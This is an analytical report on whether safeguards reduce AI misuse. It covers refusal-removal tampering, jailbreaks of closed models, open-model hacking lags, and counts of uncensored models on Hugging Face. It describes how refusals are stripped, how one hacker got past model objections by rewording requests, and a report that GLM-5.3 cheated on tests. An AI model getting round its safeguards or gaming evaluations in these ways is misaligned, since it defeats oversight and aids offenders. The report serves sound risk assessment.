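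The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how compliant, specific and convincing an answer is. All 21 models exceeded 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. One Mistral model had scored 0.64 before tampering, so it had few safeguards to remove. When the team dropped the limit on how much ability a model could lose through tampering, one model's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. It still looked dangerous by the harmfulness score, though it could probably have given little practical help.

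Hardening did not change the result much. The most effective of the five hardened versions lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but that version scored only 18% on the knowledge test before tampering, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's ability. Against a deliberately weakened attack, one defence reduced a model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. That defence might stop a casual user from removing the safeguards, but not from downloading a copy someone else has altered.

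Models with 8 billion parameters are small by current standards. In preliminary runs, the team also tampered with models of 32 and 70 billion parameters, which reached harmfulness scores of 0.88 and 0.93. By July 2026 other researchers had removed refusals from Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. It is less clear how well the newest and largest models would resist tampering.

Removing safeguards also matters more in larger models, since small models have little dangerous ability for safeguards to hold back. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared Llama and Qwen models of 0.5 to 405 billion parameters with and without safeguards, measuring refusals and abilities in biochemistry and hacking. The difference in usable dangerous ability between the two versions, which they call the safety gap, grew with model size.

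The formula for successful misuse gives the same pattern. Suppose that removing safeguards raises compliance from 20% to 75%, as in the worked example. If 3% of a model's answers work, the change adds 1.65 successes per 100 requests. If 10% work, it adds 5.5. A test on small models could therefore measure the change in compliance correctly and still understate the harm the same change would cause with a more capable model.

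### Open-weight models and closed services

Most of these tests compare open-weight models with each other, and provide little evidence about what happens when a criminal chooses an open-weight model over a closed service. SaferAI, a non-profit, compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, with Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it.

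CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports more mixed results. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. These tasks contained no statement of bad intent. Refusals therefore vary with the kind of request, and the wording of SaferAI's tasks may explain why SaferAI recorded none. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones.

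CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without any filters, as a criminal who had downloaded it could, and tested the American models' refusals with the filters that ordinary users face. This fairly compares what the two kinds of user would encounter, but not the models' refusal training, because the American models had extra layers of protection. CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusal training in place and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

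An open-weight model with its safeguards in place can refuse as reliably as a closed one. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, the two safest models were Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from the United Arab Emirates. Developers of open-weight models may also be getting more careful. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But once the weights are released, people can try to remove any safeguards trained into them.

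Closed services do not provide complete protection either. AISI reports that its testers found a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. Computer Weekly reports that finding one used to take them minutes and now takes several hours. But protection still varies between companies, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The Next Web reported that FAR.AI had found hundreds of such techniques that worked on two closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5.

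Models sometimes help with dangerous requests without any jailbreak. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 pairings of a model with software that lets it act as an agent, and the models failed to detect many concealed biological threats. Their responses depended more on alarming words than on the biology itself, so they could refuse a harmless task and assist with a dangerous one.

The comparison is therefore between weak and strong safeguards, and the strength of the closed model's safeguards depends on the user. Suppose that a tenth of the closed model's ill-intentioned users in the worked example learn a jailbreak that makes it comply with 75% of their requests instead of 20%. Successful misuse rises from 200 cases to 255, and the safeguards prevent 495 cases instead of 550. If half of the users learn the jailbreak, the safeguards prevent only 275. The closed model's developer can block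 the jailbreak, which would raise the number prevented again.

### From answers to harm

Three of the tests give a percentage for models with and without their safeguards.

| Test | What the percentage counts | Mostly or fully guarded models | Uncensored models | Same models in both groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Requests answered in part or in full | 19.2% | 80.0% | A few |
| Mai and colleagues | Answers with material ready for use | 5.6% | 22.5% | No |
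| *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment* | Harmful requests that succeeded | 14.5% | 55.5% | Yes |

In each case the uncensored models' rate is about four times as high. If ill-intentioned users, capability and follow-through were equal, an uncensored model would produce about four times as much successful misuse per ill-intentioned user. The ratios agree partly by coincidence, because the tests count different things. The ratio also depends heavily on the requests. It would be far higher for harmful instructions in Sokhansanj's test, since the original models answered almost none of them.

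The abliterated model's advantage would shrink if users repeated their requests. A user with a 14.5% chance of an answer on each try would have a 79% chance of at least one answer after ten independent tries. With the abliterated model the chance would be nearly 100%, so the advantage would fall from almost four times to about 1.3 times. Real tries are not independent, because a model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse it again, so the true figure is probably between the two. Still, tests that make each request only once best show how safeguards affect people who give up easily.

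A model that complies with a request can still give a wrong answer. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* tested three models and found that they complied often but were only moderately accurate on complex tasks. CAISI measured whether models answered its biology questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The jailbreaks that worked best tended to make GLM-5.2's answers to hacking requests less detailed.

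The graders are another source of error because most of them are language models. When prompted to invent backstories for fake dating profiles, one uncensored model in the fraud study produced an answer that included a reminder to be "authentic and honest" and advice against creating a false persona. GPT-4.1 still scored the answer 4 out of 6 for actionability. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that some high scores may be grading mistakes.

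To get closer to measuring real harm, Tech Against Terrorism compared models' answers with what a competent person could find online and checked the accuracy of answers about weapons. Fifteen of the 27 models gave an answer about weapons that went beyond public information, and nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on. This is stronger evidence than compliance alone, although a single such answer was enough for a model to be counted in either group. It also does not show whether anyone would have carried out an attack.

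Compliance tests don't capture everything the developer of a closed model can do to prevent misuse. The fraud study ran all 12 prompts in each conversation regardless of how the model responded. In real use, the developer might have noticed the pattern and closed the account partway through, which would protect later victims even if the model had already answered several questions.

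## Tests of how far open models trail closed ones

If people rarely misuse open-weight models, that could be because the models are too weak to help. Researchers usually express how far open-weight models trail closed ones as a capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it.

### Measuring a lag in months

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures lag as the number of months between an open-weight model's release and that of the first closed model to score at least as high on the same test. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 51 on a general index of hard tests, a level OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model in June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. If closed models improve faster, this difference in ability can grow while the lag in months stays the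 same.

A single test may favor one model, so researchers often combine results from many. CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from which models solve which tasks. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91% of the time.

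The research group Epoch AI combines tests into an index of general ability. It found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the gap at three months and 7 points, so open-weight models have not been catching up in general ability. The lag of any single model is much less certain than the average. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores 151.6, with a margin of error from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026.

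The measured lag also depends on the test. On a public software engineering test run by CAISI, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, compared with 81% to 90% for three leading American models. On a test that CAISI had kept private, it scored 42%, compared with 61% to 80% for the American models. The tests cover different tasks, which may partly explain the wider gap, but developers can also train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes a lag look shorter than it is. Tests that have become too easy can hide a lag completely. On three sets of school competition mathematics, GLM-5.2 and the American models all scored 95% or more.

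### The AI Security Institute's study of hacking

A model's general ability may be a poor guide to how useful it is for a particular crime, so in July 2026 AISI measured how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. Its first test had 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what an unfamiliar program does. Eighteen needed a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited someone with one to three years in the field, 19 needed three to ten years, and eight needed more than ten. Models had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt.

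GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, each depending on the ones before, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 through step 11, then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2.

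AISI therefore put the lag between the best open-weight models and closed ones at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. On the simulated attack, DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A low price can partly make up for weaker ability, because an attacker can afford more attempts.

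AISI treats the simulated attack as weaker evidence than the separate tasks because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, favours a version of the second explanation, that open-weight models can look strong on narrow tests but generalise less well. The simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so both kinds of model would probably do worse against a well-guarded company. AISI did not tune its setup to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so its results probably understate their ability slightly.

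The study also covers only hacking. It compares GLM-5.2 with closed models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was the next open-weight model to attempt the simulated attack. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models did so six or seven times. If attempts were independent, ten at that success rate would give a 65% chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, the failed attempts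 might alert the defenders.

Kimi K3 was much weaker at building exploits. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser, it scored 32% and never gained full control of its target. The leading American models averaged 76% and gained full control in about 20 of the 41 cases, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The Decoder suggests a reason why Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than in general. An American official has accused Moonshot AI of training it on the answers of one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain little about hacking. If this conjecture is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open-weight ones. The lag of open-weight models would then be partly an effect of safeguards, and a comparison that removes the lag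 would miss some of the harm that safeguards prevent.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed the gap in exploit building soon afterwards. Z.ai published its weights on 28 August 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). By Z.ai's own figures, the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Both models have the same base, and the whole gain came from further training, so a developer can narrow the gap in about two months without building a new model from scratch.

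Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 trails closed models differ. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compare its ability to build exploits with that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced less than five months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. Anthropic sells competing closed models, so it has an interest in open ones being seen as dangerous. But a test included in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its findings, supports the concern about open models. For six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates.

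*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a broader index, which Epoch AI built from about fifteen tests. It puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier, which would be before Mythos Preview. High scores also need checking. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks, but *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it also broke instructions in other tests.

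| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
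| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

For GLM-5.2 alone, estimates of the lag range from 3.4 to almost seven months. Anyone using a lag to predict a crime should therefore choose a test that resembles the crime.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Most of these tests used models as their developers released them, but an attacker can retrain an open-weight model to make it more dangerous. OpenAI tried this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build such a model from scratch.

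The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to almost zero without reducing its abilities. It then trained one version for biology by having it use a web browser and work through specialist material, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. It trained another version for hacking on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which a contestant breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

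Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of o3, a closed model OpenAI had released that April. On four of OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it about matched o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1. It was generally the best open-weight model at biology, by small margins. Without the retraining, another open-weight model already did about as well on most of the tests.

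Retraining barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. Failures usually had general causes, such as poor time management or giving up on a promising approach. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but that many on a live system would probably attract attention.

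The team retrained only gpt-oss, so the comparison with other open-weight models was uneven, as those models might also have become more dangerous with the same retraining. The study is therefore better evidence about gpt-oss itself than about how much its release added to the risk.

The study's findings on hacking soon stopped being true of open-weight models. In July 2026, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step network attack, less than a year after Wallace and colleagues had found that neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete a simpler one unaided. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, scores slightly higher than o3 on Epoch AI's general index (148.2 versus 147.3), while gpt-oss scores 140.8.

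### Why an offender's lag is longer

These lags are measured to the day a developer releases the weights, but most people can't run the best open-weight models on that day. GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 1,500 gigabytes, and the computer needs to hold most of this in fast memory. Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each parameter less precisely, which usually reduces its quality somewhat. Cornelißen reports that the most compressed version of GLM-5.3 still takes up 217 gigabytes. A desktop computer costing just over €10,000 could barely load a better version, which takes up 467 gigabytes.

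Kimi K3 is larger still, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to Forkast (2026). Even at half a byte each, those parameters would fill 1,400 gigabytes. A model with 8 billion parameters would need about 4 gigabytes at the same precision and could run on an ordinary laptop. Many of the uncensored copies in circulation are small models like this, so someone who downloads one gets a far less capable model than the headline lag suggests.

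Offenders can rent powerful servers, but the company they pay could trace them or cut them off. They can also use a hosted open-weight model, but the host may filter their requests. Cornelißen argues that anyone who can afford the hardware for GLM-5.3 could already have paid $20 for access to a closed model, so its release lowers the barrier less than the headlines imply. Cornelißen is right about cost but doesn't account for the closed model's safeguards.

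In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on consumer graphics cards matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If that still holds, an offender with only a home computer could be up to twelve months behind the best models, compared with four months for a group that can run GLM-5.2. Abilities that closed models had in February 2026 might not reach home computers until early 2027.

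Some crimes don't require the most capable models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, mostly by giving vague instructions that took little skill. Uren thinks the same man could now do as much with Qwen 3.6, which runs on a personal computer.

### The lag-matched test

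The lag-matched test compares open-weight and closed models of the same ability, and a measured lag gives it dates. If safeguards alone were preventing a kind of misuse that a closed model had made possible, the misuse should appear once an open-weight model matches the closed one and offenders have had time to adopt it:

expected date of misuse = closed model's release + capability lag + time for uptake

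Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and GLM-5.2 matched it on AISI's separate hacking tasks in June. By early December, attackers had had GLM-5.2 for almost six months. If safeguards had been the main obstacle, investigators should by then have seen more low-skilled people using AI for individual parts of an attack, such as finding a known flaw or writing an exploit for it. They should also have found GLM-5.2, or altered copies of it, on some attackers' machines. GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 of 32, so they should not have expected it to take over whole company networks unaided.

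The test works only for misuse that the closed model's safeguards were stopping. The hacker in Uren's account told the models he was doing authorised security work. In more than 1,000 sessions, they flagged his requests ten times, and he got round each objection by rewording the request. If similar attacks with GLM-5.2 followed, they would not show that safeguards had been preventing such attacks. Attacks of a kind that closed models reliably block would be more informative. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and the same techniques never worked on guarded Claude models.

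The number of attacks investigators should have seen depends heavily on how quickly attackers switch to open models. Suppose that safeguards had been preventing 100 successful attacks a month and that the attackers move to GLM-5.2 at a steady rate over a year. After six months, half of them have moved, and they have carried out 150 attacks in total. If they had all moved at the start, they would have carried out 600.

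If an attack takes three months to come to light, investigators would know of only about 38 of the 150, those from the first three months. If they can identify the AI model in one attack out of 20, they should expect about two confirmed cases, with roughly a 15% chance of none. If uptake were immediate and attacks were discovered without delay, they would expect 30 confirmed cases, and finding none would be strong evidence against the safeguards explanation.

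Several things could excuse an absence of cases in December 2026:

- GLM-5.2 may not match Opus 4.6 at what the crime requires. It fell behind on the long attack, and real networks have defenders.
- Offenders may lack the hardware to run it or think it not worth the trouble. Some complain about the local models they have tried.
- A closed model may still be the easier choice for anyone who can invent an innocent reason for a request.
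- Defenders may have used the delay. Fasano and colleagues write that Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If they fixed enough of them, attackers who later got a similar open-weight model would have fewer ways in. Restricting access would then have prevented attacks, even though the test showed no increase.
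- Attacks may have happened without anyone tracing them to a model.

Closed models improved during the same months, so a general rise in AI-assisted hacking after June could have come from them. Cases would be better evidence if investigators found that an open-weight model was used and if a closed model of similar ability would have refused.

It is too soon to apply the test to the closed models of April 2026. If GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview when its weights came out in late August, attackers had been able to use a model that capable for just over three months by early December. If open-weight models trail by six to seven months, as Barry's figure suggests, they would not have matched Mythos Preview until October or November.

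The hardware excuse should weaken during 2027 if home computers catch up as quickly as they did in 2025. The argument that defenders used the delay has no such time limit, so anyone who relies on it should be able to show which flaws defenders fixed before attackers could exploit them.

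## Counts of uncensored models, downloads and applications

How much misuse to expect from models without safeguards depends on how many people run them and what those people want. Nobody can observe either directly, so researchers have used public data to count the uncensored models on Hugging Face, their downloads, and the applications people build on them.

### How many uncensored models there are

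The most detailed count is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by 10a Labs, an AI security company. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and reviewed everything published by 15 prolific makers of uncensored models. It found 17,727 repositories, pages that hold the files of a model or dataset. GPT-5 sorted them and rejected 30% as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models, published between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers.

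More than 1,000 accounts had published an original uncensored model, and 61% had published only one. Repackaging is far more concentrated, with three accounts publishing 52% of the copies. The copies keep a model available even if Hugging Face deletes the original.

Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters made up 41% of the entries. Most people who run any open-weight model choose a small one, so this doesn't set uncensored models apart. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and found that those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about 75% of downloads.

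Keyword searches miss uncensored models whose makers don't describe them that way. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for these by tracing how models were made. A model's page often names the model it came from and the data used to train it, so the team linked 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets into a network. They labelled 1,218 of the models as uncensored and 1,218 as guarded, then trained a neural network to classify the rest from their descriptions and the models and datasets linked to them. A model trained on a collection of toxic answers, for example, probably lacks safeguards even if its page doesn't say so. The method identified 11,598 uncensored models as of July 2025. The team tested 84 of them and judged them all uncensored. About three quarters of the 11,598 were compressed copies, which leaves roughly 3,000 others.

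Journalists have based figures on the labels that makers attach to their models, most recently Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

| Source | Period or date | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without adequate safeguards, including copies | 11,598 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | Repositories found through terms such as "uncensored" and "roleplay" | 8,608 |
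| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Repackaged copies | 8,164 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three labels for removed safeguards | Over 6,500 |

These figures can't be read as a trend because their definitions differ more than their dates. NPR does compare the same kind of model over time, and it reports a tenfold rise in abliterated models on Hugging Face from about 600 in 2024. But some of that rise may come from people using abliteration who would previously have removed refusals by fine-tuning.

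The number of models is also a poor guide to danger, because ten thousand weak ones add little to what an offender can do.

### Downloads

Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in total. But the most downloaded model on their list, with almost 20 million, is a base model from the French company Mistral. A base model has not yet been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, so nobody had removed safeguards from this one. Lin and colleagues include it because they count any model that lacks adequate safeguards, whether or not someone removed them.

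The ten most downloaded models account for about 85 million downloads, or 47% of the total, and most of them are general-purpose releases. Most people who download a popular base model probably use it for something ordinary. Offenders can also use a model that was never trained to refuse, and one of the ten reportedly powered chatbots marketed to criminals. Only 8% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads, so the average number of downloads per model is far from typical.

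In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj identified uncensored models by terms in their names, labels and descriptions, so his count includes fewer ordinary releases. He counted 43.1 million downloads of these models, though about a tenth of the repositories had no download figures. One ordinary 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba had 38.4 million. The uncensored models together had about 13% as many downloads as Meta's Llama family, which had about 324 million that same month, according to Lambert and Brand.

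Even a correct download count is hard to interpret. Hugging Face's public figures count requests for a model's files, and many of these come from software that repeatedly fetches the same model. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, an analysis of Hugging Face's records from June 2020 to August 2025, used a stricter internal count of at most one download per user per model per day. This count still overstated the popularity of old models, because outdated software kept loading them without putting them to any real use, so the analysis excluded downloads made more than a year after a model's creation. At least two of the ten most popular models on Lin and colleagues' list have been on Hugging Face since March 2022, so this rule would exclude all their downloads after March 2023.

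Download counts can also understate use. Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models they studied on other hosting sites too, and Hugging Face's figures don't include downloads from those sites. One download can also serve many people. A sexual role-play service in their study had more than 14,000 active users and ran on two uncensored models, which its operator might have downloaded only once each.

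### Applications built on uncensored models

Applications are better evidence than downloads of what people do with a model. 10a Labs searched GitHub, the main code-sharing website, and found 1,643 projects that used or recommended an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37% of them, and security tools and document-processing tools made up 16% each. The company classed 411 projects, or 25%, as explicitly malicious.

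That 25% covers more than hacking, because the company's definition of malicious includes fraud, malware and any content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. The company found 257 security tools and nine dedicated malware generators, so at least 145 of the malicious projects were neither. The remaining 1,232 projects were all labelled "ambiguous", so the study gives no estimate of how many were harmless. GPT-5 did the sorting on Hugging Face, and nobody checked a sample of the classifications by hand.

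Lin and colleagues had two security professionals read the projects found on GitHub. The reviewers judged 14 of the 229 projects that used uncensored models, or 6%, to be malicious. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling, and most of the rest had benign purposes. Part of the gap between this figure and 10a Labs' 25% may reflect a real increase, since 10a Labs' data run eight months later. But 10a Labs also searched more widely and used a different definition, and either could explain the whole gap.

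Neither percentage is a share of users. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars, an average of about seven each. Stars are a kind of bookmark, so many of these projects probably have few users besides their authors.

Lin and colleagues also looked for commercial websites. They found 188 that appeared to offer uncensored text generation and identified the models behind 65, of which 52 used uncensored models. Of those 52 sites, 37 offered sexual role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. The sample overrepresents sexual sites because two of the seven directories searched list only sexual chatbots, but sexual uses are also more common than hacking in the models' descriptions. Makers advertise about 30% of the 11,598 models for sexual role-play and fewer than 4% for offensive hacking. A general-purpose uncensored model can still write malware, so the descriptions show what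 makers think will attract users and are only indirect evidence of what users do.

### The removal tool of November 2025

Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals took some knowledge of its internal workings. Then a developer released a free tool that does it with a single command. 10a Labs found no models made with the tool in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's original uncensored models. New originals averaged about 89 a month in the 22 months before the tool and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of accounts that had ever published one rose from about 640 to more than 1,055.

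Economists would call this a supply shock, a sudden change in how easily people can produce something. The tool probably does not explain the whole increase. It accounted for roughly 55% of the new originals, and the remaining 150 or so a month are still well above the earlier average of 89. Some makers may have used the tool without saying so, since the method is unknown for a fifth of all originals. The release of new models to alter may also have contributed. Sokhansanj had found that growth was slowing by August 2025 and linked this to a shortage of notable releases. Alibaba then released a popular new model family in February 2026.

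The number of new applications began to climb faster in mid-2025, before November, which suggests that a shortage of uncensored models had not been holding back their use. Developers created about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. 10a Labs notes that a popular program for running models at home was maturing when the acceleration began. Users can install a model from the program's own catalogue with one command. The program appears in the instructions of 43% of the applications, while 14% mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. A single family of uncensored models, which the catalogue offers by default, powers 30% of the applications.

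10a Labs concludes that the number of applications depends more on ease of installation than on the number of models. That is plausible, but the evidence is mainly that installation became easier and applications increased at about the same time. Overall use of open-weight models was also growing quickly. According to Lambert and Brand, total downloads of the leading ones rose sixfold in the year to March 2026, and new uncensored applications rose five- or sixfold over a somewhat earlier period. The growth in uncensored applications may simply reflect this wider growth. A count of applications built on ordinary open-weight models would help to settle this.

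The timing does not show that few people want uncensored models. Thousands already existed by November 2025, so someone satisfied with one of them had little need for the 250 more added each month. The data also end less than five months after the tool's release, and they count people who build applications, a small minority of those who use them.

The tool's release is a weak natural experiment because criminals who wanted an uncensored model could already get one. If AI-assisted crime had stayed flat after November 2025, that would be little evidence of whether safeguards had been preventing it.

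The tool may matter more for new models, by shortening the wait for an uncensored version. Stokel-Walker reports that by early October, weeks after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, Hugging Face had taken down a version whose maker had removed its refusals and marketed it for cyberattacks. Other models advertised for hacking stayed up. In a lag-matched test, removing the safeguards should therefore add only weeks to the time offenders need.

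### The missing denominator

Download counts are a bad substitute for the number of users when calculating a misuse rate. Suppose investigators had traced 1,000 crimes to the uncensored models in Sokhansanj's count. That would be one crime per 4,300 users if the 43 million downloads came from 4.3 million people, but one per 430 if repeated and automatic downloads meant there were only 430,000 people. The published data don't show which is closer.

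Even an accurate count of users would not reveal how many of them misuse the models. NPR found people on X who said they had made pornography with abliterated models, and someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched a bombing with an "uncensored" AI. Security researchers and hobbyists also use such models. These are anecdotes, and nobody has surveyed a representative sample of users. The developer of the tool that removes refusals told Stokel-Walker that it turns a model into "an answering machine". The description is fair in the limited sense that removing refusals does not reveal what anyone intends to ask.

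SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* comes closest to supplying a denominator. SentinelLABS and the security company Censys spent 293 days scanning the internet for publicly accessible computers running open-weight models. They found 175,108, of which at least 201 (about one in 870) gave their models a standard set of instructions to ignore safeguards. The researchers could read the instructions for only about a quarter of the models, so the true share may be nearer one in 200. A broader category, instructions that could enable harmful activity, made up 7.5% of those the researchers could read, according to a Reuters report on the same research (Carrier Management, 2026).

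These figures are based on instructions, so they miss uncensored models that run with ordinary instructions. They also cover only people who left their computers exposed, usually by accident, which would exclude careful criminals. Strangers can use an exposed computer too, so its owner's instructions may have little to do with what people ask the model.

The best denominator would be the number of requests, but only someone who runs or monitors a service can count them. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) counted requests to online image tools, some of which the investigators set up themselves, and found that 73% were sexual. Nobody has a comparable figure for text models that people run at home.

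### How self-selection distorts the rate

Even if the counts were perfect, users of uncensored models would still differ from users of closed services. In the invented example below, each group has 100,000 users, and each ill-intentioned user makes one harmful request. The guarded service complies with 20% of these requests and the uncensored model with 80%, about the rates Sokhansanj measured for original and altered open-weight models.

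| | Guarded service | Uncensored model that attracts offenders | Uncensored model that attracts mostly hobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill-intentioned users | 1,000 (1%) | 5,000 (5%) | 200 (0.2%) |
| Compliance rate | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Harmful requests answered | 200 | 4,000 | 160 |

With the same users, removing the safeguards would quadruple the number of harmful requests answered. But a researcher who compared the two models' actual users would find that the uncensored model answered 20 times as many harmful requests if it attracted offenders, and a fifth fewer if it attracted mostly hobbyists. The first result would greatly exaggerate the effect of safeguards, and the second would make them look slightly harmful.

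Offenders may or may not turn to uncensored models. On one cybercrime forum, a user asked how to get round a model's refusals to make scam calls, and another recommended the tool for removing them. But if most offenders get by on closed models with a cover story, the users of uncensored models are mainly people who want sexual fiction, privacy or a technical hobby.

The mix of users probably also changes over time. When removing refusals and installing a model took skill, users were likely to be enthusiasts or determined offenders. As both get easier, casual users join them, and the share of users who misuse the models could fall even while the number of crimes rises.

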